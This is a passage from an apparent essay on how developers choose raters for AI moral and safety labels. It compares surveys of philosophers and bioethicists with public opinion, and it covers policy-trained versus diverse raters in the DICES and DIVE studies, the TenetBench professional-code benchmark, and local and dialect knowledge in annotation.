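A better reply is that ethicists disagree about moral theory. If they simply copied one another, they should agree about theory too. And if many of them apply different theories to reach the same verdict, they reach it partly independently. This is good evidence against general conformity but weaker evidence against political bias, because no political party has a position on whether virtue ethics is better than Kantianism. Liberals could divide evenly over theory and still get their opinions on abortion from their politics. The questions about police budgets and preferences in hiring seem to be better evidence against political bias, since they are political and philosophers split on them anyway. The majorities on other questions did not come from simply following a party line, although liberals outside philosophy disagree about police budgets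 too.

Boespflug relies most on the answers of conservative philosophers. If politics determined ethicists' views, conservatives would reliably take conservative positions. Boespflug reports that on most controversial issues they did not. For example, half the conservatives in each survey favoured banning the sale of high-capacity magazines for guns, and most thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage.

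However, a sample of 48 with ten liberals for every conservative can include only about four conservatives. Their percentages fit this number, since nearly all are 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. The exceptions, 66% and 67%, would result if two conservatives took one side, one took the other and the fourth took neither. By the same reasoning, the first survey can have included no more than about 33 conservatives, and its percentages would all fit a group of about 20.

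If a survey includes only four conservative ethicists and three of them agree with something, the true share among all conservative ethicists could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Such figures are unstable. Between the two surveys, the share of conservatives who thought early abortion should be legal rose from 11% to 75%, and the share who wanted capital punishment to be illegal fell from 47% to zero. The results for philosophers as a whole hardly changed.

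The comparison has a further problem that a larger sample would not fix. Boespflug asks whether conservatives all take the conservative side, when the more useful comparison is between conservatives and everyone else. If conservatives split down the middle on a question while nearly all their colleagues take one side, politics still predicts a philosopher's answer quite well. The first survey allows a rough version of this comparison:

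| Opinion | All who took a side | Conservatives who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| People judged to be dangerous should not be able to buy guns | 98% | 90% |
| Capital punishment should be illegal | 85% (specialists) | 47% |
| Abortion should be legal after rape or incest | 93% | 33% |
| Doctors may help patients to die | 78% (specialists) | 21% |
| Abortion should be legal in the first trimester | 91% | 11% |

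A gap between 91% and 11% is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only about 20 conservatives. So on abortion and assisted dying, Boespflug's data fit the worry about politics better than the reply to it. The agreement about selling guns to dangerous people is more reassuring, because even most conservatives agreed with the majority.

The gaps don't show that politics came first. A student might conclude that abortion is permissible after reading the arguments and become more liberal as a result, or religion might influence both their politics and their view of abortion. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right, because Boespflug questioned each person only once. But a developer can't cite conservative ethicists as an independent check on the profession's view of abortion, because there were hardly any of them and most of those in the larger survey disagreed with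 that view.

### What American bioethicists think

Bioethicists study ethical questions in medicine and the life sciences. They are more like the advisers a developer might hire than most philosophers are, since many already help hospitals with difficult cases or sit on committees that review research. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the Views in Bioethics Survey, which covered 824 bioethicists in the United States, and compares their opinions with the public's where similar data existed.

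No single qualification makes someone a bioethicist, so the researchers needed a working definition. According to Pierson's summary, they tried to contact everyone who had presented at the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities' conference in 2021 or 2022, or who was affiliated with a US bioethics training programme. Of the 1,713 people they contacted, 48% completed the survey. In the podcast episode *Emily Largent and Govind Persad*, Pierson and Gibert add that 63% had a PhD, 25% a medical or nursing degree and 12% a law degree. Many bioethicists are therefore specialists in a field such as medicine or law as well as in ethics.

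They were unusual in other ways. On the podcast, Pierson and Gibert say that 87% were liberal, compared with 25% of Americans, and 4% were conservative. The sample was 81% white. Pierson told Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, that 61% had at least one parent with a degree beyond college, and that fewer than half belonged to an organised religion.

Most of these bioethicists (87%) considered abortion ethically permissible. While 82% accepted choosing among embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition, only 22% accepted choosing for traits such as eye colour or height. They were more divided on whether clinicians may help patients end their lives, which 59% thought permissible. Only 15% thought it permissible to offer payment for organs.

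The American public is less accepting of abortion than bioethicists are, and more accepting of payment for organs. The two groups roughly agree on assisted dying. This pattern is hard to explain by politics alone. In Boespflug's first survey, conservative philosophers were much less accepting of assisted dying than their colleagues, so we would expect bioethicists, who are heavily liberal, to be more accepting of it than the public. Something else may make bioethicists less accepting, or the two groups may have been asked questions too different to compare closely.

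When life-saving treatment is scarce, the public tends to favour younger patients, while bioethicists tended to say that preventing a death is equally important at any age. Some readers of Pierson's summary found the bioethicists' view bizarre, since it seems to imply that saving a centenarian matters as much as saving a 20-year-old. One reader suggested that bioethicists dislike any policy that sorts patients by personal characteristics.

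Pierson suspects that the form of the question strongly influenced this result. The survey asked at which of several ages it is most important to prevent a death. Someone who clearly preferred saving the young, but could not decide between a one-year-old, a ten-year-old and a 25-year-old, might have picked "equally important" to mean "unsure". She thinks that many more would have rejected equality if the survey had asked about it in a yes-or-no question. If she is right, part of the gap between bioethicists and the public is an artifact of the answer options. Similarly, if a developer gives raters two chatbot replies and an "equally good" button, some raters will probably press it when they are unsure.

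### A second survey of bioethicists

At about the same time, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala surveyed the field in a different way, as reported in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (2024). They wrote to people who had published in nine bioethics journals in 2021, and to the editors and board members of those and ten other journals. They received 200 responses, probably including some from outside the United States.

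Their results broadly agree with those of Pierson and colleagues. Among respondents, 77.5% thought abortion was permissible and 73.5% thought voluntary euthanasia was. Almost all (95%) thought patients should be free to refuse treatment that would benefit them, and 85.5% rejected the death penalty, which is very close to Boespflug's figure. Bioethicists disagreed most about transgender issues. About a third (35%) agreed that children with gender dysphoria should have access to puberty blockers, 33.5% disagreed, and the rest could not say or did not know enough.

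The second survey makes it less likely that the first one's results came from an unusual choice of conference or questions, but it can't rule out a bias across the whole profession.

Religion made a large difference in both. Among atheists in the second survey, 10% disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 60.5% of theists. On euthanasia the figures were 3.7% and 75%. As a rough estimate, if a panel consisted only of atheists and theists who answered at these rates, theists would have to make up about 79% of it before half the panel disagreed that abortion is permissible, and about 65% for euthanasia. So a moderate increase in the number of religious bioethicists would shrink the majorities without reversing them, provided the newcomers answered like the theists already in the field.

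### What the gap with the public means

Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, sees no reason to regret that bioethicists and the public differ. Bioethicists have studied ethical theory and know the medical facts. They can be freer of the emotions and prejudices that affect public opinion, they rely on research rather than anecdotes, and they are trained to balance values such as a patient's autonomy and welfare. Gregg would therefore expect their conclusions to differ from the public's. Gregg would welcome agreement with a public that had learned the relevant facts and debated the question thoroughly, but calls it "poor bioethics" to yield to public opinion for the sake of trust.

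If bioethicists have these advantages, their disagreement with the public is a reason to hire them, but Gregg offers little evidence that they do. Their knowledge of medicine is easy enough to check. Their freedom from irrelevant influences is harder to check, and in the experiments on order and wording, trained philosophers showed little or no advantage over other educated people. Gregg also expects bioethicists to nudge society towards progressive positions on subjects such as reproductive rights. A conservative could reasonably reply that a profession with 20 liberals for every conservative would think itself fit to guide society in this way even if it wasn't.

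Pierson is more worried about the gap. She told Kusterbeck that bioethicists may differ from the public because they have studied these questions for years, or because the field attracts people with certain backgrounds or opinions. She thinks a homogeneous field lacks the range of experience it needs and may neglect the problems of marginalised people. The Bioethics Today editorial *The Future of Bioethics* likewise blames the field's privileged make-up for its weak connection with the public, and urges bioethicists to do work that is relevant to people's lives.

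Writing for a Christian medical association, Cranston (2024) agrees in *At the Table or On the Menu* that the field is unrepresentative, but objects that Pierson and colleagues dwell on race and say little about the shortage of religious and conservative bioethicists. Cranston says the researchers warned readers not to infer from a consensus that the question is rightly settled. He doubts the warning will help much, because people tend to be swayed when they hear that most experts agree.

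The two complaints call for different remedies. Recruiting more bioethicists from poor families or ethnic minorities would make the profession fairer to people who want to join it, and might bring in experiences it now lacks. But if the recruits had the same politics and training as their colleagues, they might also share the profession's errors on abortion or organ sales. Demographic diversity is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a panel's members will make different mistakes. The survey's researchers also note, in a reply to commentaries summarised on PhilArchive, that including more religious voices may get in the way of other kinds of inclusiveness.

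Govind Persad, a law professor who worked on the survey, suggests on the podcast that a gap between bioethicists and the public is a problem only if there is no good reason for it. He says around 10% of the public will tell a pollster that the earth is flat. Nobody would want 10% of bioethicists to believe that for the sake of balance. His test seems right, but it is much easier to apply to the shape of the earth than to abortion, where people disagree about which reasons are good.

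His colleague Emily Largent thinks that disagreement between bioethicists and the public may not matter in research, where the bioethicists' views may simply be more thoughtful. It matters more when bioethicists advise on a patient's care or on public policy, because people may see the advice as illegitimate. That concern is about who is entitled to decide, so it would remain even if the bioethicists were right.

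Schonfeld wrote *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* (2024) as president of the society whose conference supplied many of the survey's respondents. Some members want the society to adopt official positions on questions where most bioethicists agree. Schonfeld refuses, arguing that members who disagreed would lose equal standing to challenge those positions. Recording the view of an 87% majority as the single correct label has a similar effect.

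Schonfeld also doubts that the survey describes bioethicists in general. As many as 32,000 people may do ethics work in American hospitals, and most of them neither present at conferences nor teach on degree programmes. In a commentary published alongside Gregg's, Bernard Lo likewise suspects that the survey underestimates strong opposition to abortion and assisted dying, because it left out many people who work for religious hospitals and colleges. Pierson replies that a looser definition of "bioethicist" would have meant worse contact details and fewer replies. She is probably right, but the results therefore apply to academic bioethicists, and a developer who recruited ethics advisers from hospitals might get different labels.

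### How the label on organ payment changes with the group

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to sell a kidney for $30,000 if the law allowed it. The chatbot replies that it would not be, and raters must label the reply acceptable or unacceptable. American bioethicists and the American public would probably choose different labels.

| Group | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
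| 824 US bioethicists | Is it ethically permissible to offer payment in exchange for organs? | 15% yes |
| Americans, 2012 poll | Would you support modest compensation for organ donors? | About 60% yes |
| 2,666 US residents, 2019 | Would you prefer a system that pays kidney donors to the present one? | Strongly divided, and about 18% would switch to favouring payment if it produced enough extra transplants |

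The 2012 figure comes from a poll for NPR and Thomson Reuters, described in NPR's *The Ethics Of Compensating Organ Donors* (2012). The 2019 results are from *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elías, Lacetera and Macis, 2019).

If raters judged the chatbot's reply in line with these answers, a panel of five randomly chosen bioethicists would have less than a 3% chance of a majority choosing "acceptable". For five members of the public, with 60% in favour, the chance would be about 68%. Nearly a third of such public panels would give the same label as the bioethicists, because five people are too few to reflect a 60–40 split reliably. With a few hundred people in each panel, the two labels would almost always differ.

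Chance can't explain the gap between 15% and 60%, because the margin of error on the bioethicists' figure is only two or three percentage points. Nonresponse can't plausibly explain it either. For half of everyone Pierson contacted to approve of payment, about 82% of those who did not reply would have to approve, compared with 15% of those who did.

A more serious difficulty is that the two groups answered different questions. Bioethicists judged whether offering payment is ethical, while the public said whether they would support a policy. Someone might think it wrong to pay for kidneys and still support doing so because several thousand people die waiting for one every year. "Modest compensation" also sounds milder than "payment", and the 2012 poll covered bone marrow as well as organs. Bioethicists themselves distinguish between parts of the body, and are more divided about paying blood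 donors, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute. Cranston reports that Pierson and colleagues acknowledged that the methods differed too much to compare bioethicists directly with the public on organs. The gap is so large that it is probably real, but nobody knows its true size.

The 2019 survey shows that much may depend on details the bioethicists' question left open. Healio's *US survey shows public support for kidney sales* (2019) reports that each person considered one hypothetical system, in which donors received either $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in another form, from either a public agency or the patient who received the kidney. Elías and colleagues found that people objected most to direct payment by patients. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they list the usual ethical objections, which include exploitation, coercion and unfair allocation of organs. Payment by patients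 seems to invite the objection about unfair allocation, because rich patients could buy kidneys that poorer patients could not afford.

Bioethicists may have had such a market in mind when they answered. If so, some of them might accept a public agency that paid every donor the same amount and gave kidneys to the patients who needed them most, and some of the public might join them in rejecting private sales. The developer could ask both groups about the same fully described system to find out. If they agree about that system, their original disagreement was mostly about what "payment" meant. If they still disagree, they weigh the moral considerations differently or disagree about facts, such as how freely poor donors would choose.

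Politics could explain the gap only if liberals and other Americans disagreed sharply about payment. If liberal bioethicists think as other liberals do, no more than about 17% of liberals could approve of payment, because liberals make up 87% of the field and only 15% of the field approves. About 74% of other Americans would then have to approve for overall approval to reach 60%. A poll that reported answers by political group would easily show such a difference. If most liberals outside bioethics turned out to favour payment, politics could not explain why bioethicists oppose it.

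The profession's history may matter more. A reader of Pierson's summary who works on medical trials pointed out that bioethics developed in response to abuses in medical research, and that its training still emphasises protecting people from exploitation. That emphasis could be a shared bias that makes bioethicists see coercion in fair bargains, or it could equally reflect insight into how poor people fare when others want the use of their bodies.

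Evidence about what happens to paid donors could help decide between these explanations. If most later regretted the sale or had sold under pressure from creditors, the bioethicists' caution would look justified. If most were healthy and glad of the money, the worry about exploitation would be weaker, though someone who thinks organs should never be for sale would have no reason to change the label.

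## Raters trained to apply a written policy

Bioethicists and the public may have disagreed about payment for organs partly because each respondent had to guess what "payment" covered. A developer can prevent this guessing by writing a policy and training raters to apply it. Trained raters usually agree with one another much more often than people giving their own opinions do, so their labels look more trustworthy. But they mostly agree about what the policy implies, so if the policy is wrong, they can agree on wrong labels.

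### How training produces agreement

Suppose a company wants consistent labels for the reply that encourages the daughter to cut off her mother. It defines a reply as harmful if it recommends ending contact with a relative, unless the user has described abuse. Raters will want to know whether belittling someone on every call is abuse, so the company adds an example in which a father mocks his son's job every week, and notes that this is not abuse. Most raters who have read the example will label the reply to the daughter harmful. If the company had counted the mockery as abuse, most of them would have labeled the reply acceptable.

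In what Röttger and colleagues call *prescriptive* labelling, raters apply one belief, set out in guidelines, whether or not they share it. In *descriptive* labelling, they say what they think, and the results resemble a detailed opinion survey. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content rules needs prescriptive ones. A developer who doesn't choose between them gets labels unsuited to either purpose.

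A definition alone may not be enough to make raters agree. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, raters given detailed guidelines agreed closely, but a third group of 20 people, given only a short definition, had a kappa of 0.15. That was about as low as among people giving their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The people with the short definition apparently fell back on their own opinions.

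Developers often add calibration rounds, in which raters label the same practice items and discuss their differences. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), Trager, Ziabari and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months to recognise moral language in Reddit comments. The training included lectures, readings, practice labelling and checks on how well the students agreed. Early on, the students discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed labels. The researchers then kept five of them for most of the work, partly because of how well they agreed with the others, so some of the later agreement probably came from choosing people who already thought alike.

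Trager and colleagues warn that trying to maximise agreement can artificially inflate it, so they encouraged the students to be consistent without ignoring their own beliefs. This is sensible advice for studying moral language, but it mixes labelling by the manual with labelling by personal belief, and a student can't do both when the two conflict.

Calibration can also change the policy. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) had six annotators practise on 200 passages for *The Moralization Corpus*, a collection of German texts. The researchers used the resulting disagreements to find ambiguous categories, then added examples and special rules to the manual before the main round.

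Some disagreements remain after these steps, and developers often settle them by *adjudication*, in which a senior person decides the disputed items. In an earlier step of the same project, pairs of annotators decided whether each passage was moralising at all. They agreed well (kappa was 0.71), and one of the paper's authors decided the passages on which they disagreed. The finished dataset therefore has a single label for every passage, but the labels on the disputed passages reflect one person's decision.

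### Who makes the moral judgment

A rater who calls the reply to the daughter harmful under the company's policy is answering a question about the policy. The moral question is whether the daughter needs a reason as serious as abuse to leave her mother, and whether belittling is serious enough. Someone at the company answered that question when they wrote the example about the father. In the model of unanimous raters, the policy would be a common cause that determines nearly everyone's answer. Even if a hundred raters apply the example correctly, their agreement is therefore about as much evidence on the moral question as the opinion of the person who wrote the policy.

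Raters trained on a written policy are still experts in applying it, but they may not know whether the policy is right, just as a tax adviser can tell clients what they owe without knowing whether the tax is fair.

One objection is that no policy decides every case. Röttger and colleagues point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation, which raters have to fill with their own judgment. A policy against "demeaning" replies leaves them a lot to decide. The raters therefore make many smaller moral judgments within the general one made by the policy's author. These smaller judgments can be hard to detect if the raters settled on a shared reading of the policy during calibration. They will agree about what is demeaning, but their reading may have come from whoever argued best in the practice sessions, and the author may not know about it.

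*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which rule they used for each item, because the link between rules and labels is usually lost. If raters had noted that the example about the father decided the daughter's case, a company that later changed its mind about the example could find every label that depended on it. If raters could name no rule for an item, the company would know they had used their own judgment.

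Outsiders can read a written policy and object to it, but only if they have access to it. Röttger and colleagues mention that the 300 pages of guidelines used by Facebook's moderators reached the press in 2021 through a whistleblower.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) criticises treating disagreement among raters as technical noise. This criticism applies less well to prescriptive than to descriptive labelling, because disagreement over a rule usually means that somebody misread the policy or that the policy is unclear, and the developer should fix either problem. But a rater may also resist a rule because it gives an outrageous result in some case, and a developer who only retrains that rater loses a useful warning about the rule.

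### Trained raters and a diverse public on the same images

If policy-trained raters answer a different question from everyone else, their labels should differ from other people's in ways that depend on the policy. Google researchers tested this with about 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image an AI model had made from it. They report the results in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) and in a 2025 paper by Rastogi and colleagues that presents the data as the DIVE dataset. Both papers seem to use the same ratings, so their agreement is not a replication.

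The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to make image generators produce unsafe pictures from innocent-looking prompts. The five policy-trained raters had marked each pair of prompt and image as safe, unsafe or unsure. The diverse raters, about 630 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, used a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". Each pair received 20 to 30 or more of their ratings.

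A quarter of the images were safe according to most of the trained raters but unsafe according to the diverse raters. Images involving bias or stereotypes, from prompts such as "beautiful secretary" and "a group of typical scientists", produced the most disagreement. One woman commented that "a secretary does not have to be a woman". The diverse raters found problems in many such images that the trained raters had passed. This happened much less often with violent images, and some that the trained raters had called unsafe did not bother the diverse raters.

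This is probably because it is easier to write a rule about blood than about a stereotype. A single picture of a glamorous secretary may break no rule, and people often object to the model drawing secretaries this way every time. Two automated safety classifiers had similar trouble. Both classifiers and the trained majority passed 307 of the 450 bias images (68%), compared with 87 of the 250 violent ones (35%).

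The choice of reference labels determines whether the disagreement is described as the trained raters missing a quarter of the harmful images or the public raising a lot of false alarms. For its main comparison, the 2024 paper treats the trained raters' labels as correct and measures how well the diverse raters match them. The 2025 paper uses the diverse raters' scores as the reference and reports the trained raters' "false negatives". We can't tell from the data which reference is right, because the trained raters were applying a policy and the diverse raters were saying what they and other people would find harmful.

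The figure of a quarter also depends heavily on how the researchers chose the images. They wanted disputed images, so they prioritized pairs on which the trained raters had split or had disagreed with the person who submitted the image as unsafe.

| Trained raters (out of five) who said "unsafe" | Pairs in the original collection | Pairs in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,768 | 366 |
| 1 | 447 | 228 |
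| 2 | 219 | 165 |
| 3 | 196 | 134 |
| 4 | 281 | 52 |
| 5 | 2,308 | 55 |

A majority of the trained raters called 53% of the pairs in the original collection unsafe. The share in the study was 24%, because the study left out nearly all the pairs that all five raters had called unsafe. The public therefore had many more chances to find harm where the trained raters had not than to find no harm where they had. The disputed images were a quarter of those in the study, or about a third of those that the trained majority had not called unsafe. If the same third applied to the original collection, about 15% of its images would be disputed. The true figure may well be lower, since the trained raters were more often unanimous there.

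The two groups also used different scales. The diverse raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The researchers used the higher of the two scores, then took the most common result for each image. This makes the public look more sensitive, because people generally expected others to be more offended than they were themselves. The size of any gap also depends on which of the five scores counts as "unsafe", a choice that the trained raters' form did not require.

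Nobody recorded the trained raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so the gap could come from their demographics as well as their training. Among the diverse raters, women gave higher scores than men on average, and Black raters higher than White raters, but the differences were modest. A randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater with a probability of about 0.57. Black raters were also the ethnic group closest to the trained raters on bias, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that training makes people overlook it. A better test would train a random half of one diverse pool on the policy and compare the two halves.

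### The opposite pattern in chatbot conversations

An earlier Google study of text found experts to be stricter than the public. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A diverse group of 123 Americans judged every conversation, and the researchers dropped 19 of them for careless work. Each conversation also had a "gold" label from one of the company's trust and safety experts, which five more experts checked. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Moving Beyond "Gold Data" in AI Safety Evaluation*, compared the two sets of labels:

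| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of diverse raters: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Majority of diverse raters: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

Because the researchers chose the conversations so that half were unsafe, the table doesn't show how often experts would find harm in ordinary use. But the public was clearly more lenient than the experts. It passed 60% of the conversations the experts called unsafe and objected to only 8% of those the experts called safe.

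In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot said it might not be the best one to ask, then asked why the user wanted to know. The experts marked this as unsafe because of bias, while 70 of the 104 remaining raters thought it was safe. Perhaps the public saw a polite deflection and the experts thought that a chatbot should reject the premise. If so, they disagreed about how a chatbot ought to respond when a user says something racist, not about what this one had done.

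The public and the experts agreed very closely on violent or gory conversations (a correlation of about 0.96) but much less on those containing personal insults (0.25), although there were too few conversations on each topic for precise estimates. Among the reasons for calling a conversation unsafe, the correlation was lowest (0.39) for breaches of the company's own policies, such as its rule against promoting brands. Both groups cited this reason about equally often but for different conversations, as one would expect if only one group knew the policy well.

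Unlike ordinary policy-trained raters, the experts who supplied the correct answers also wrote the rules. Their job was to "define safety rater guidelines" and oversee evaluations.

Rastogi and colleagues noticed in 2024 that their images showed the opposite pattern from the text study. They did not claim to explain it, but suggested that images may be more open to interpretation, since a text that mentions an "Asian man" leaves less doubt about who is in it than a picture does. Differences in method could also account for some of the reversal. The image study started mostly with items that the trained raters had passed, and it used the higher of two harm scores. The text study balanced safe and unsafe items and took a majority of simpler answers. Neither study therefore seems enough to conclude that policy training makes people more lenient or more strict, and the effect presumably depends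 on the policy.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, propose treating such gaps between experts and the public as differences in expertise rather than errors. The experts know the company's policies and the reasons behind them, and the public knows from experience what hurts people. This describes the groups fairly, but developers should still be able to call some labels wrong. Someone who has never read the rule about brands can misapply it, and an expert can misjudge what upsets people.

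### Better perception or a lower threshold

Training could also help raters see things they would otherwise miss, and Becker and colleagues give some evidence on this. Their project looked for passages that moralise, which it defined as using moral values to support an explicit or implicit demand. For example, a sentence counts if it notes that women still earn less than men although Germany's constitution guarantees equality, because it implies that women should be paid the same. Labelling a passage as moralising doesn't imply that moralising is good or bad, but raters still need judgment to apply the label.

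Five people labelled 150 passages using the same detailed instructions. The three experts, who had worked on the project for between one and more than two years, marked an average of about 38% as moralising. The two student assistants, who had a few months' experience, marked 23–24%, or roughly 22 fewer passages.

The researchers explain that familiarity with the project broadens what people detect, because the everyday idea of moralising is narrower than the project's definition. If so, the experts had learned to apply the word to more things, rather than to get better at noticing what ordinary people call moralising. But the researchers also say that experts caught more implicit cases, which sounds like better perception. For example, a student who reads the sentence about pay as a plain statement of fact may have missed something in it.

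If experience only lowers the threshold for calling a passage moralising, experts and students would rank the 150 passages in the same order, from most to least moralising, but the experts would draw the line further down. If experience improves perception, the experts would rank implicit demands higher than the students do. The project could test this by asking each student to pick the 57 most moralising passages (38% of the total). If the students picked the same ones as the experts, the difference would be one of threshold.

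The experts seem to have marked somewhat different passages than the students did, as well as more of them. The AI models in the study marked 59% of the passages, so if the two groups had differed only in their threshold for marking a passage, the experts' labels should have been closer to the models', but the students' labels were closer. With only five people, though, the difference could reflect individual habits.

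Even a change in the order would not prove that the experts judged more accurately, because the only standard to check them against is the project's own definition, and the project lead was one of the experts. The same problem arises if raters spend a year applying the company's policy on family estrangement and begin to find harm in replies they once thought harmless. They may have learned to notice how advice about estrangement can do harm, or they may just have adopted the company's caution.

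### Scoring answers against professional codes

A developer that doesn't trust its own moral judgment can use a policy that others have written. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) uses fifteen Russian codes of professional ethics, for notaries, doctors, auditors, journalists and others. An automated system wrote 3,433 requests that a professional might make but that conflict with a particular clause, and paired each with a legitimate request from the same situation. An AI judge then read the clause and a model's answer and decided whether the answer broke the clause. The judge found that eleven of the fourteen model set-ups tested broke the clause on most of the conflicting requests.

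Borrowing a code moves the moral judgment to whoever wrote it, usually a professional body. Such a code has advantages over a company's private rules because it is public and its writers know the work. But clients and patients, who also have an interest in how professionals behave, may have had no say in it. Codes are also less definite than they look. A researcher who read 745 clauses from such codes found that only about one in five could be broken by text alone, and about a third contained no norm.

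To test whether the AI judge was applying the rule, the researchers took 300 answers it had found in violation and replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The verdict changed to "no violation" in 91% of cases. Developers could test human raters the same way by giving half of them a policy with one clause changed. Raters whose labels stayed the same on the affected items would probably be giving their own opinions.

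To check the AI judge, three specialists rated each of 1,860 answers, and an adjudicator settled what they had left unresolved. All three specialists gave the same verdict on whether the clause was broken in 75% of cases, so about a quarter of these labels depended on one person. For the 660 answers to legitimate requests, the measured rate of violations changed considerably with the method of combining the ratings:

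| Method | Answers that broke the clause |
|---|---|
| The adjudicator's decision is final | 13.6% |
| The majority of specialists decides, and the adjudicator only breaks ties | 18.9% |
| Every specialist's rating counts separately | 21.3% |
| AI judge | 12.3% |

The adjudicator must have cleared at least 35 answers that most of the specialists had marked as violations. The AI judge's violation rate is 1.4 percentage points below the adjudicated rate, which could easily be chance, but 6.7 points below the majority's. A developer who preferred the majority would therefore conclude that the judge was too lenient.

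The specialists and the AI judge also saw the same notes on how each request might lead to a breach. When the researchers removed the notes from the judge's instructions, its agreement with the adjudicated labels on conflicting requests fell slightly, from 0.915 to 0.872 on a scale that corrects for chance. Some of the original agreement may therefore have come from the shared notes. Anichkov and colleagues say that agreement between the judge and the panel does not show "that either is right".

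The adjudicator may have read the clauses more carefully than the specialists, or may have required a more serious breach to call something a violation. If a second adjudicator independently reviewed the same disputed answers, the results would show how much of the difference came from one person's standard. If both cleared the same answers, the lower rate would be a better guide to what the codes require, provided the two had not learned to read the codes from the same teacher.

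## What specialist knowledge and first-hand experience add

Suppose a family therapist says the reply encouraging the daughter to cut off her mother is harmful, and a crowdworker says it isn't. Before choosing between their labels, a developer could ask whether they would still disagree if they had the same facts. The therapist might point out that a controlling partner could have turned the daughter against her mother. If the crowdworker then calls the reply harmful too, they had disagreed about a fact, and the developer has a reason to defer to therapists on similar items. But the crowdworker might accept this possibility and still think that adults should feel free to leave relationships that hurt them, which is a disagreement about values. The therapist could be right about values too, but knowing more about families doesn't show that, so the developer would need another argument for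 deferring.

### How to run the test

The test works better with groups. Suppose 80% of therapists and 40% of crowdworkers call the reply harmful. The developer writes a note explaining what therapists know and gives it to a new random group of crowdworkers. If 75% of them call the reply harmful, the facts in the note account for most of the gap. If only 50% do, three-quarters of the gap remains.

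The crowdworkers might also change their labels because the note sounds authoritative, or because they guess what the developer wants. The developer could check for this by giving a third group an equally authoritative note whose facts are irrelevant to the reply.

A gap that remains can have causes other than values. A therapist who has listened to hundreds of families may recognise a pattern that she can't put into a note. People who agree about everything else may also guess differently about facts that nobody knows, such as how the daughter will feel about the break in ten years. Experts and the public should each share what they know, because someone who has cut off a parent may know things that the therapist doesn't.

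### Local knowledge in Chicago

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared two pairs of raters on 1,851 tweets with images, posted by young Chicagoans with gang ties. They wanted to build a system that could detect possible pathways to violence. One pair, the "domain experts", were Black Chicagoans whom a local violence prevention organisation had picked for their knowledge of the area's language and gangs. The other pair were social work students who had studied the gangs' history and rivalries, observed 20 users' accounts for a week and labelled 100 practice posts. All four raters labelled each tweet for aggression, loss and substance use.

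Paired experts and students disagreed about aggression on 19.0% of the tweets and about substance use on 6.2%. In roughly 95% of the disagreements over aggression, only the experts saw it. Many of these tweets showed a hand gesture, and the pairs disagreed on about 42% of tweets with a gesture.

Interviews with the experts explained some of the differences. "Throwing up" a gang's sign shows affiliation, while "throwing down" the sign insults the gang. The experts recognised a handmade card in one tweet as the kind people send from prison, so they labelled the tweet as loss. They identified the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed, and a house with a line of people outside as a place that sold drugs.

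Anyone could use these facts once they knew them. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the same project. The team's computer scientists were puzzled that people in the photos held handguns by the clip, until they learned that an extended clip was a status symbol. Hiring more students would not have revealed what the hand signs meant, since neither student was significantly more likely to mark a tweet as aggressive when it included a gesture.

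But knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have marked doubtful tweets as aggressive because someone they knew could die if they overlooked a threat. The students may have used the label less to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. These are different opinions about which mistake is worse, and they could remain even if every hand sign were explained. The two experts didn't fully agree either. One marked 13.4% of the tweets as aggressive and the other marked 20.3%.

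The labels for substance use show another kind of disagreement. When a picture showed a joint, the pairs disagreed about a quarter of the time, nearly always because the students marked substance use and the experts did not. The project's definition covers images of any drug except cigarettes and alcohol, which seems to support the students. But the researchers deliberately gave the experts no definition, because they wanted to learn how people from the community understood the labels. Perhaps the experts thought a joint was too ordinary to be worth reporting. If so, the two pairs disagreed about what the label was for, and the developer has to settle that before asking who applied it better.

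### What information about dialect changes

Some expressions sound hostile only to people who don't use them. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", but an automated toxicity detector scored the first sentence at 95% and the second at 6%. Sap, Card and colleagues give this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) and trace the problem partly to crowdworkers' labels. In one widely used set of about 25,000 tweets, crowdworkers were more likely to have labelled a tweet offensive the more it resembled African American English (a correlation of 0.42).

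The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweets. The second also saw each tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third had instructions to consider the author's likely race directly. For tweets in African American English, the results were:

| Information given | Could offend someone | Offends me |
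|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% yes | 26.9% yes |
| Dialect | 33.1% yes | 23.2% yes |
| Likely race | 30.1% yes | 18.0% yes |

All the differences from the first group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether the raters themselves took offence.

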